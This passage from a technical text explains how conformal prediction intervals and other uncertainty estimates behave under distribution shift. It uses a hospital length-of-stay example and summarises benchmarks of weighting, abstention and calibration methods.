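With hundreds of input variables, a classifier can separate calibration cases from new ones almost perfectly, and a few calibration cases then get enormous weights. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead uses *kernel mean matching*, which chooses the weights directly so that the weighted averages of a large family of smooth functions over the calibration inputs match their averages over the new inputs as closely as possible. Every weight must lie between 0 and a cap, and the average weight must be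 close to 1.

The cap reduces sampling error but adds bias. With a cap of 30 in the hospital example, and weights that averaged exactly 1, the effective sample size would rise from 40 to about 107, but the older patients would carry 30% of the weight when they should carry half.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the coverage error by the remaining mismatch plus a term that depends on the effective sample size. With 95% confidence, the second term is about 6.2/√(effective sample size). At the hospital's effective sample size of 40, this term is 0.99, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would take an effective sample size of about 15,500. The bound is useful for understanding the tradeoff between the two terms, but it is too loose to guarantee coverage with a calibration set of ordinary size.

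Their selective version also drops new cases that have little support in the calibration data. In tests on molecules unlike the calibration ones, it kept half of the new cases. For one toxicity dataset, coverage missed its target by an average of 41 percentage points without weights, 7 with classifier weights, 5 with kernel mean matching and 1.5 with the selective version. On a blood–brain barrier dataset, the selective version still missed by 21 points. Its results also look better than they would on all the molecules, because they leave out the ones that were hardest to match. At Hospital B, a rule that keeps the best-supported half of patients would keep the half under 80.

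### Coverage from one particular calibration set

The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi studies the coverage obtained with a single calibration set. In one simulation with known weights, the standard weighted threshold gave coverage below the target for about half of the calibration sets.

How much coverage varies depends on which patients have the largest errors. If errors are equally large at all ages, the effective sample size of 40 is about right, and coverage at a 95% target has a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 percentage points. If the largest errors all belong to older patients, Pournaderi's analysis gives an effective size of about 20 and a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The second case is more realistic for a model trained on few older patients.

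A hospital can set its coverage target above 95% to be confident that actual coverage reaches 95%. By one of Pournaderi's formulas, being 95% confident of this would require a margin of about 14 points here, which would put the target above 100%. The margin drops below 5 points only with about 6,300 calibration patients in the same age mix, about 62 of them over 80. That 62 is close to the 59 that Vovk's exact formula requires to calibrate one group on its own.

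Small groups are much less of a problem. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one. Its members get a weight of 21, but the effective size shrinks by a factor of only about 5, because they account for only part of the 5% of cases that a 95% set may miss. The analyst could also cap the weights at 1 and aim for 96% to allow for the resulting error. This wouldn't work for a group that makes up half of the new population, because the allowance would have to be too large.

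### A shift of limited size

Sometimes nobody can say what has changed, only that it can't be much. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for this situation that makes no assumption about the kind of shift. The analyst gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for cases expected to resemble the new one. Then

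coverage loss ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case.

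Suppose a hospital has 500 recent records within a distance of 0.01 from today's patients, and 500 old records within 0.10. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 11 percentage points. Giving the old records a weight of 0.1 lowers this bound to 3.6 points and leaves an effective sample size of about 600. Giving every record a weight of zero would eliminate the loss but make every interval infinite.

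These weights lose no coverage if the data are exchangeable, and they can handle an unknown shift if it is small. Likelihood-ratio weights can handle a large shift, but the shift must be known. Between Hospital A and Hospital B, the age distributions alone differ by a distance of 0.49. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 74 points, so it is useless there. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the model's errors, which may have changed much less than the patients. But Hospital B needs outcomes to measure these errors.

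Another approach is to enlarge the sets until they would work for the worst shift considered possible. There are simple rules for three kinds of limit:

- If no event's probability changes by more than 0.03, a 98% set for the old population covers at least 95% of the new one.
- If no kind of case becomes more than B times as common, an error rate of α/B in the old population keeps the new one below α. Hospital A's B is 50.5, so it would need a 99.9% set, whose threshold is the largest of all 1,010 errors.
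- If the shift adds at most one day to any patient's error, adding one day to the threshold is enough.

Barber and colleagues cite a more general method by Cauchois and colleagues, which covers every distribution within a chosen *f-divergence* (a family of measures of difference between distributions) of the old one. All these guarantees apply only if the actual shift stays within the chosen limit. Hospital A can justify its 50.5 from the age shares if nothing but the age mix has changed, but any limit on changes in the outcomes themselves has to come from labelled data or medical knowledge.

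### Label shift and unlabelled cases

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the description. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with the condition from 30% to 46%, calibration patients who have it get a weight of 0.46/0.30 = 1.53, and the others get 0.54/0.70 = 0.77. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the hospital tests each possible outcome using that outcome's weight.

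The hospital can estimate the new share of patients with the condition from unlabelled patients. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it. If it flags 42% of the new patients, the share s must satisfy 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.42, which gives about 46%. This works only if the change is a label shift. The hospital could also calibrate separately for each outcome, which needs no weights.

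With a new scanner, the diseases are as common as before, but the images of each one look different. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies this case. Weighting the old images by their likelihood ratio is not always enough here, because p(y | x) may change. The paper starts from *pseudo-calibration*, which labels the new images with the classifier's own predictions and calibrates on these labeled images.

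The obvious weakness is that the predicted label always gets the best score, so the threshold comes out too low. The resulting sets contain at most one label, barring ties, so their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − L − λρ,

where L is the classifier's loss on the old data, counting narrow successes as partial errors. The average distance that the images of each class have moved is ρ, and λ limits how fast the classifier's margins can change with distance. With an 80% target, a loss of 0.10 and a shift term of 0.15, the guarantee is only 55%.

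Their improved version raises the threshold by replacing the predicted label with a random one wherever the classifier is very uncertain. It uses labelled old data to set the uncertainty cutoff. They tested both versions on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100) and handwritten digits (MNIST), with altered appearance and added noise. The target was 80%, and the figures in brackets are the average number of labels per set.

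| Images and noise level | Calibrated on old labels | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels, improved | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52% | 49% | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
| MNIST, 1.6 | 37% | 51% | 76% (2.7) | 80% (3.2) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% | 33% | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

The improved version helped in every row, but overshot in two and fell short in two. Someone without labels for the new images could not tell whether it had overshot or fallen short.

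### What no correction can do

If Hospital A had no calibration patients over 80, the likelihood ratio for that group would be infinite. The calibration data would contain no information about the model's errors on these patients, so no finite interval could carry a guarantee. Lawal and colleagues point out that an infinite interval is the right answer in this case. Abstention can also occur when the populations overlap but the effective sample size is small, and in their tests exact weights did not make abstention less frequent.

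Estimated weights can hide a lack of overlap. Tibshirani and colleagues kept one classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 because it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which produces an infinite weight. Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 calibration patients, all under 80, and Hospital B supplies 10,000 unlabelled patient descriptions, half from patients over 80. With the same probability limits, an 85-year-old gets a weight of 99 and each calibration patient gets 5. The calibration patients then have 98% of the total weight, which is more than 95%, so the method returns a finite 95% interval for the 85-year-old based entirely on prediction errors for younger patients.

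Conditional shift is harder to notice. Suppose the model's errors for patients over 80 at Hospital A are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 days, so a 90% interval extends 4.1 days either side of the prediction. If otherwise identical patients at Hospital B stay three days longer because fewer nursing homes can take them, coverage falls to 67%. The patients' descriptions are the same, so the method uses the same weights and returns the same intervals.

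No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this change. Two versions of Hospital B could have identical patient descriptions, with stays as long as Hospital A's in one and much longer in the other. Any method that uses only the descriptions from Hospital B must produce the same prediction sets for both versions. Those sets can be valid for both only if they are wide enough for either, and choosing that width requires a limit on how much the stays could differ. Pseudo-labels don't help, because they are derived from the same descriptions and the old model.

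With labelled outcomes from 19 of its own patients over 80, Hospital B could build a finite 95% interval for that group by ordinary conformal prediction, without assuming anything about how the two hospitals differ. If half of its records came from patients over 80, it would need about 38 records, which would cost about $1,900 at the earlier price of $50 each. The interval would remain valid only while Hospital B's patient population stayed the same. Methods that update the sets over time need a continuing supply of labels.

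| What has changed | Usable method | Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, with overlap | Likelihood-ratio weights, or separate calibration for each group | p(y \| x) is the same and the weights are accurate | A small effective sample size, or very wide or infinite sets |
| Anything, by a small amount | Fixed weights, or sets enlarged for the worst case | A known limit on the size of the shift | Coverage on new labelled cases below the guaranteed level |
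| How common each outcome is | Weights by outcome, or separate calibration for each outcome | Cases with each outcome look the same as before | An estimated share below 0 or above 1 |
| The appearance of each class | Pseudo-calibration | Outcomes are as common as before, the change is small and the classifier is accurate | Many uncertain predictions, or low coverage on new labelled cases |
| Inputs outside the old support | Abstention, or new labelled cases | None for abstention | Finite sets where there are no calibration cases |
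| p(y \| x), by an unknown amount | New labelled cases | Future cases resemble the newly labelled ones | None without labels |

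## Testing uncertainty estimates on shifted data

Labelled cases can show whether an uncertainty estimate stays reliable under a shift, but only if the test includes a shift, and most tests do not. Researchers usually train on a random share of their data, test on the rest and count how often the intervals contain the true outcome. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable. The conformal guarantee requires this exchangeability, which deployment tends to break.

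Rare cases also stay rare in a random split. If Hospital A tests its length-of-stay model on a random 30% of its 1,010 patients, only about three of the 303 test patients will be over 80, so overall coverage would barely fall even if the model failed on all of them.

### Building a graded test

Lawal and colleagues split the data along a variable that will change once the system is in use, such as temperature, speed or calendar time, and make the split more severe in three steps. For Hospital A, that variable would be age.

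- **No shift.** Choose a cut-off age, keep only the patients below it, and split them at random.
- **Soft shift.** Put each patient in the training data with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the patient's age exceeds the average. Everyone else goes into the test data.
- **Hard shift.** Train on everyone below the cut-off and test on everyone above it.

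Under the soft shift, a patient of average age has a 50% chance of entering the training data. The chance falls to 18% at one standard deviation above the average age and to 5% at two. The training and test data both span all ages, but the test patients tend to be older. Since the assignment depends only on age, this is a pure covariate shift with a known likelihood ratio.

Hospital A has too few patients over 80 to test uncertainty estimates rigorously at that age. If it records exact ages, it can instead train a model on patients under 70 and test it on those in their seventies, then repeat this with cut-offs at 60 and 50. Good results wouldn't prove that a method works for patients over 80, but a method that fails in the decade above each cut-off will probably fail above 80 too.

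All tuning has to use only the training data. A hospital that chose its settings by looking at outcomes for patients in their seventies would be using information it won't have about the next group.

A test can also vary the amount of training data. Detavernier and De Bock trained classifiers on 50, 100 or 200 cases and replaced 0%, 10% or 20% of the training feature values with wrong ones. They then compared how well standard uncertainty measures and measures of *robustness* ranked predictions by reliability. Robustness is how far one can distort the model before its prediction changes. For a simple Bayesian classifier, the better robustness measure performed best on 6 of 14 datasets with all the training data and no corruption, and on 9 with 50 cases and 20% corruption. The best measure in an easy test may therefore not be the best when data are scarce and shifted, although random errors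 in the training features are a much simpler change than a move to a new hospital.

### Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets

Lawal's team ran the broadest graded test of prediction intervals, using seven public engineering datasets. In five of them, the hard test cases fall outside the training range of an input: concrete more than 28 days old, buildings with more glass than any in the training data, a power plant during its hottest hours, and yacht hulls and naval turbines at higher speeds. In the other two, the test inputs overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the outcome changes because turbofan engines develop an additional fault or an air-quality sensor enters its first winter.

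The team tuned 12 methods on only the training portion of the data, used each to produce 95% intervals, and repeated everything five times. NGBoost, the quantile forest and LightGBM are built from decision trees, as are the models underlying split conformal prediction and both versions of conformalised quantile regression. The figures are averages over the seven datasets, and interval width is expressed as a share of the outcome's full range.

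| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network (variational) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
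| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformalised Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, on the few cases answered | 0.36 |

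Without a shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and outputs changed.

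Coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74). The typical error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and the turbofans, but 70-fold for the yachts. Even the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift (split conformal, NGBoost and the quantile forest) had coverage of only 0.40 to 0.55, because their intervals did not widen as their errors grew.

The team compared methods on coverage and width together using the *Winkler score*, where lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. A 10-day interval that misses by half a day scores 30, which is worse than the 25 for a 25-day interval that contains the outcome. No method had the best score on more than two datasets under hard shift, and a statistical test found no consistent ranking (p = 0.63). With seven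 datasets, that test could detect only large differences, so the methods may still differ.

Weighted conformal prediction kept its coverage by abstaining on 85% of the hard-shift cases, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Even so, on the concrete dataset it answered only about eight cases per run and covered 67% of them. Under soft shift, abstention rose as the effective sample size fell, from at most 1% on the four datasets where that size exceeded 120 to 26% at a size of 38 and 76% at a size of 7. Hospital A's weighted calibration set has an effective size of about 40, which is in the range where abstention becomes common.

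As the worst-group column shows, overall coverage can hide lower coverage in one group. The ensemble's coverage under soft shift was 0.91 overall but 0.81 in its worst group. For three of the datasets, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst group tends to be the one furthest from the training data. Chance explains some of this gap. If four groups of 15 test cases each had true coverage of 0.95, the lowest observed coverage would average 0.89. But most groups in the benchmark were larger, and the conformalised Gaussian process had a gap of only 0.04 on the same cases, so chance does not explain the ensemble's full gap of 0.10.

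Tuning did not help with extrapolation either. The team compared each tuned method with its default settings, making 280 comparisons at each level of shift. Improvement on held-out training data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement on unshifted test cases, 0.40 with improvement under soft shift, and 0.04 with improvement under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default 49% of the time, which is about chance.

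### Three ways to fail beyond the training range

The causes are visible in the building dataset, where the task is to predict a simulated building's heating load from its shape and its share of glass. The training buildings had at most 25% glass, while every building in the hard test had 40%. The hard-test buildings had an average heating load of 25.4 kWh/m².

Models built from decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glass. A tree splits the inputs at thresholds and gives every case in a group the same prediction. All inputs beyond the last threshold fall into the same group, so the prediction and its interval stay constant while the true outcome keeps rising. Coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it adjusts the interval by an amount learned from buildings where the interval was already in the right place. In the same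 way, a tree model trained on patients under 70 treats a 79-year-old like a 69-year-old.

The Gaussian process predicted 21.9, which is even further off, because its prediction returns to the prior mean far from the training data. Its interval also widened, so it covered 0.48 of the buildings, and the conformalised version covered 0.72. How much the interval widens depends on the kernel. With the default kernel, coverage was 0.08, and 0.25 for the conformalised version. On the naval turbines, the default kernel gave full coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Tuning the kernels there cut the conformalised version's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54. The training data contain almost no information about which kernel is right outside their range.

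The deep ensemble came closest, at 24.5. The networks in this benchmark continue their last linear trend beyond the data, which happened to suit heating load. But on average over the seven datasets, the ensemble's errors under hard shift were among the largest. Its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger (the median rank correlation was 0.65), but they were too narrow, with coverage of 0.60.

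This failure is the easiest to repair. Suppose the ensemble's intervals for three patients extend 2, 4 and 6 days either side of the prediction, and the errors are 3, 6 and 9 days. Multiplying every interval by 1.5 would cover all three patients. A method that gave every patient the same interval would need to extend it 9 days either side to do so. The multiplier has to be fitted on labelled cases from the new population, because Lawal's team did not test whether one fitted on the training population would be large enough. The result is consistent with Young's formula for linear models, which allows uncertainty estimates to be ranked correctly but scaled wrongly.

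### A sensor's first winter

The air-quality data are the only data in the benchmark that come from a real deployment over time. A low-cost device stood beside an accurate analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. The team trained the models on data from before 1 December to estimate the carbon monoxide level from the device's signals, then tested them on the 2,573 hours after that date.

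On held-out hours from before December, the methods the team tracked monthly had coverage of 0.93 to 0.97. From December to March, monthly coverage was 0.69 to 0.74 for the Gaussian process, 0.77 to 0.84 for the deep ensemble and 0.86 to 0.93 for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage dropped as soon as winter began and stayed low, so validation on the preceding months would have given no warning.

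The Gaussian process was among the best methods for extrapolation but among the worst on the winter data. At most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range on any single input. A Gaussian process widens its intervals little when inputs resemble its training data, even if the relationship between the inputs and the target has changed, as it had here because of cold weather and ageing. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of the winter hours, and its intervals contained the true value in 95% of the rest, but its coverage guarantee did not apply because p(y | x) had changed.

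Three of the other datasets came from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, so the benchmark contains less field evidence than its size suggests. Each dataset had one shift variable and one cut-off. The team capped training sets at 3,000 cases and tried only a few settings per method, so more data or tuning could change individual results. The collapse of the tree models does not depend on those choices, since it follows from how trees work.

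### Image classifiers and the choice to abstain

The first tests to increase distribution shift in steps used classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted two collections of photographs in 16 ways, each at five intensities. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the gap for those predictions is 0.20.

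The standard calibration method was *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data. It gave low calibration error on ordinary test images, but the error rose considerably as the images were more strongly distorted. Deep ensembles performed best under distortion, and using five networks gave most of the benefit.

Later work supports the finding about temperature scaling more strongly than the one about ensembles. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, temperature scaling left one model's calibration error under moderate cloud at 0.40. An ensemble reduced another model's error at mild and moderate severity but increased it at the highest. Conformal sets also become less reliable on shifted data when they are calibrated only on clean images. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally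 Robust Optimization* (2026), the coverage of split conformal prediction on noisy photographs fell from 0.87 at the lowest noise level to 0.50 at the highest.

A classifier that may abstain only needs its confidence to rank cases correctly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such a classifier with an ideal one that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, then the best possible accuracy when it answers a share c is

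1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

If a classifier is right on 80% of all cases, its ideal version is always right when it answers 80% of them and 89% right when it answers 90%. The *selective classification gap* is how far the real classifier's accuracy falls below this ideal. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves the gap unchanged, because the classifier still answers the same cases. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, but in one set of experiments it hardly reduced the gap, while ensembles reduced it most.

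The gap grew with the severity of corruption in CIFAR-10 photographs, and it also grew on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy cases. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the gap also grows when accuracy falls, even if the ranking gets no worse. For example, if the ranking is random and the classifier answers half of the cases, the gap is 5 points at 95% accuracy and 30 points at 70%. In Mucsányi's benchmark, however, the ranking did get worse on CIFAR-10.

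The rule for abstaining also affects how much the abstention rate changes on shifted data. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares a width rule, which abstains when an interval is too wide, with a *gate*, a part of the model trained to decide when to abstain. The researchers fixed both rules on ordinary data and then applied them to the unusual ends of 18 tabular datasets. The median rise in the abstention rate was 19 percentage points for the gate and 5 for the width rule. On some datasets, the width rule abstained less often on the unusual cases than on the ordinary ones.

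An uncertainty estimate can detect unfamiliar inputs and still be a poor guide to when a model should abstain. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), models trained to recognise which scanner had produced a fetal ultrasound image were better at detecting unfamiliar images. But their uncertainty was a worse guide to when a second model, which identified the anatomical view, should abstain. Whether a scanner is familiar does not determine how easy its images are to read.

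### Patients from another cohort

The medical evidence looks more encouraging at first. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) trained a model on the North American ADNI cohort and tested it, without retraining, on 300 patients from the OASIS-3 cohort. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with a bootstrap ensemble of five networks. This estimate rose by a factor of 1.21 to 1.47 across the three clinical measures the model forecast. The aleatoric estimate stayed within 10% of its value on ADNI, as it should if the new patients are unfamiliar but no more variable.

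The epistemic estimate also helped find errors. The 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses. The reported balanced accuracy of 0.75 suggests that roughly a quarter of the 300 diagnoses, or 75, were wrong. If so, doctors who reviewed those 90 most uncertain records would find about 46 of the errors, and about 14% of the 210 unreviewed diagnoses would still be wrong.

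But the increase was small compared with the loss of accuracy. The balanced error rate for diagnoses more than doubled, from 12% to 25%. For the main severity score, the aleatoric part of the spread was more than three times the epistemic part, so the reported increases would widen the total spread by less than 10%. OASIS-3 also lacked six of the model's inputs, which the researchers replaced with ADNI averages. They argue that this made the new patients look artificially alike, so the true increase in uncertainty may be larger. The missing inputs probably also caused some of the errors, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of moving between cohorts.

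Coverage often fell when researchers measured it on new patients. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) tested prediction sets for grading eye disease on a five-point scale. The sets were calibrated on one collection of images and tested on two others. On the first external collection, with a 95% target, adaptive prediction sets from one network contained the true grade for only 75% of severe cases. Severe disease made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of the images in this collection. Restricting the sets to adjacent grades raised coverage of severe cases to 94.5% and made the sets only slightly larger. On the second external collection, with a different network, the restricted sets contained the true grade for only 74% of all cases.

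*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a test of recalibration on an external image collection. The researchers recalibrated with 1,000 labelled images from the collection and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The two sets were random halves of one collection and therefore exchangeable, so the test doesn't show how the original calibration would have performed.

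The new labels may be unrepresentative. Suppose 40 of 100 older patients at Hospital B have the condition, but doctors test only the 50 they suspect have it, and 35 of those do. The rate among labelled patients is then 70%, while the true rate is 40%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies this problem with intensive-care records, where laboratory results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and evaluated it at three others. Methods that corrected only for differences between the hospitals' patients, or only for selective testing, could misjudge the model's performance when both problems were present.

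### Why the findings differ

These studies measure different properties of an uncertainty estimate: whether it rises on unfamiliar cases, whether it ranks cases by their likely error, and whether its intervals are wide enough to cover the errors. Shrinking every interval to a tenth of its width would preserve the first two properties but destroy coverage. The Alzheimer's estimate rose on unfamiliar cases and ranked errors moderately well. The engineering ensembles also ranked errors well, but their coverage was poor. The two results are therefore compatible. The Alzheimer's study supports using the estimate to choose which patients to review, but it does not support trusting the width of the intervals.

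The shifts also differ in how far the test data lie from the training data. OASIS-3 has more patients with established dementia than ADNI, but ADNI includes some too. The yacht training data include none of the test speeds, and a hull's resistance rises steeply with speed. Errors in forecasts of resistance or length of stay also have no fixed limit, while a diagnosis can take only three values, which limits how wrong a model can be.

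Results also depend on which methods are compared. Ovadia and colleagues compared only neural networks, leaving out Gaussian processes because they were hard to train on the largest datasets. Their finding that ensembles did best on distorted images is therefore compatible with Lawal's finding that none of trees, Gaussian processes and networks was consistently best on engineering data. Hospital B's older patients are scarce in the training data and may also have a different risk, so neither result is a safe basis for choosing a method there unless the hospital runs its own test.

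### What to put in a test report

A useful report gives interval coverage and width, worst-group coverage, the abstention rate and the ranking of errors, both without a shift and at each level of shift. Suppose Hospital A trains three methods on data from patients under 70, then tests their 95% intervals for length of stay on 200 patients in their seventies. The results, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

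| Measure | Split conformal, random split under 70 | Split conformal, ages 70–79 | Deep ensemble, ages 70–79 | Weighted conformal, ages 70–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of answered cases | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.80 | None answered |
| Average width | 12 days | 12 days | 13 days | Infinite |
| Coverage in the worst age band | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.72 | None answered |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
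| Rank correlation of width and error | None (constant width) | None (constant width) | 0.6 | None answered |

The ensemble's intervals are wider where its errors are larger, so a few dozen labelled outcomes could make it useful by correcting the scale. Split conformal prediction has slightly better coverage, but it could reach 95% only by widening every patient's interval equally. The last column correctly indicates that the calibration data contain nobody in this age range, although it looks like a failure.

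Evaluators should also report the abstention rate separately for each group. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. Even without bad intent, an overall abstention rate of 1% at Hospital A could mean that the system abstains on every patient over 80.

Each figure should come with the number of cases it is based on. With 100 patients in an age band, a method whose true coverage is 0.70 has almost no chance of covering 90 or more of them. If Hospital A tested the method on its ten patients over 80, the method would cover nine or ten of them about 15% of the time, and the hospital could easily conclude that the intervals work.

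## Using domain knowledge where the data run out

Testing a method on patients in their seventies can reveal that it fails just beyond its training data, but cannot show how it performs on patients above 80. Any prediction outside the support of the training data rests on an assumption about how the pattern continues. We cannot check that assumption against the data, because models that agree everywhere inside the support can differ by any amount outside it. For example, a linear model extends the trend, while a decision tree holds its prediction constant. Knowledge from physics, physiology or experienced practitioners can give us a reason to prefer one assumption over another, though we still have to make one.

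Data also run out sooner than the range of each variable suggests. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark for models of river flow, illustrates this with a 40-year record of 14,610 days. If six variables are each divided into ten bands, they form a million combinations, and the record can include at most 1.5% of them.

### A dose beyond the data

Suppose Hospital A has given patients a blood-pressure drug at doses of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mg, and their blood pressure fell by an average of 3, 6, 8 and 10 mmHg, each with a standard error of 1 mmHg. Hospital B wants to know what to expect at 100 mg.

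The simplest model is a straight line through zero. Its least-squares slope is

(5×3 + 10×6 + 15×8 + 20×10) / (5² + 10² + 15² + 20²) = 395/750 = 0.527 mmHg per mg.

The alternative is a saturating curve,

effect = M × dose / (dose + k),

where M is the largest effect the drug can have and k is the dose that produces half of it. With M = 40 and k = 60, the curve gives 3.1, 5.7, 8.0 and 10.0 mmHg at the four doses. The line gives 2.6, 5.3, 7.9 and 10.5. Both fit to within the standard error, but at 100 mg the line predicts a fall of 53 mmHg and the curve predicts 25.

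Even with the saturating form, very different values of M fit the data almost equally well. At doses well below k, the effect is close to (M/k) × dose, so the data mainly determine the ratio of M to k.

| Maximum effect M (mmHg) | A value of k that fits (mg) | Largest miss at the four doses | Prediction at 40 mg | Prediction at 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 0.7 | 13 | 16 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 16 | 25 |
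| 100 | 173 | 0.5 | 19 | 37 |
| No maximum (straight line) | None | 0.7 | 21 | 53 |

If pharmacologists know from related drugs that the maximum lies between 35 and 45 mmHg, the best-fitting curves predict 23 to 27 mmHg at 100 mg. Allowing for measurement error widens this to about 22 to 28 mmHg. Knowing the limits on the maximum removes most of the range of predictions, which data from extra patients on 5 mg could not do, however many there were.

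### Equally good models that disagree

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. These models may behave very differently on data from other populations.

The simplest example from D'Amour's team is an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Infections initially grow at 0.1 per day both for a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 and for one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But at the peak, 6% of the population is infected at once with the first disease, compared with 30% for the second. The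 team found models that fit the same early data but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside knowledge, such as how long patients shed virus and how often people meet.

Large networks have the same problem. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated ones, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies did better on the distorted ones. In another experiment, two networks for detecting diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in their training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

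Other failures occur because a shortcut improves the fit to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. Any model that fit those data well would use the ink. Under underspecification, by contrast, a sound model may fit just as well as the others, and the developer needs an extra test or constraint to find it.

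### Expert ranges and constraints

An expert's judgement can enter a Bayesian model as a prior. In *elicitation*, an interviewer asks the expert for a middle value that the true rate is equally likely to exceed or fall below, then for a low value with a 5% chance that the rate is below it and a high value with a 5% chance that the rate is above it. Suppose a geriatrician gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.60 for the over-80s at Hospital A. A Beta(13, 16) distribution roughly matches these answers, so the opinion counts as much as data from 29 patients. Adding the ten real patients gives a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.33 and 0.13 under the uniform prior.

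If the geriatrician had instead given a range of 0.40 to 0.50, the opinion would carry as much weight as data from about 270 patients, and the real patients would hardly affect the estimate. Interviewers can check for overconfidence by asking experts questions whose answers the interviewers already know. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only half of those answers, the ranges are too narrow.

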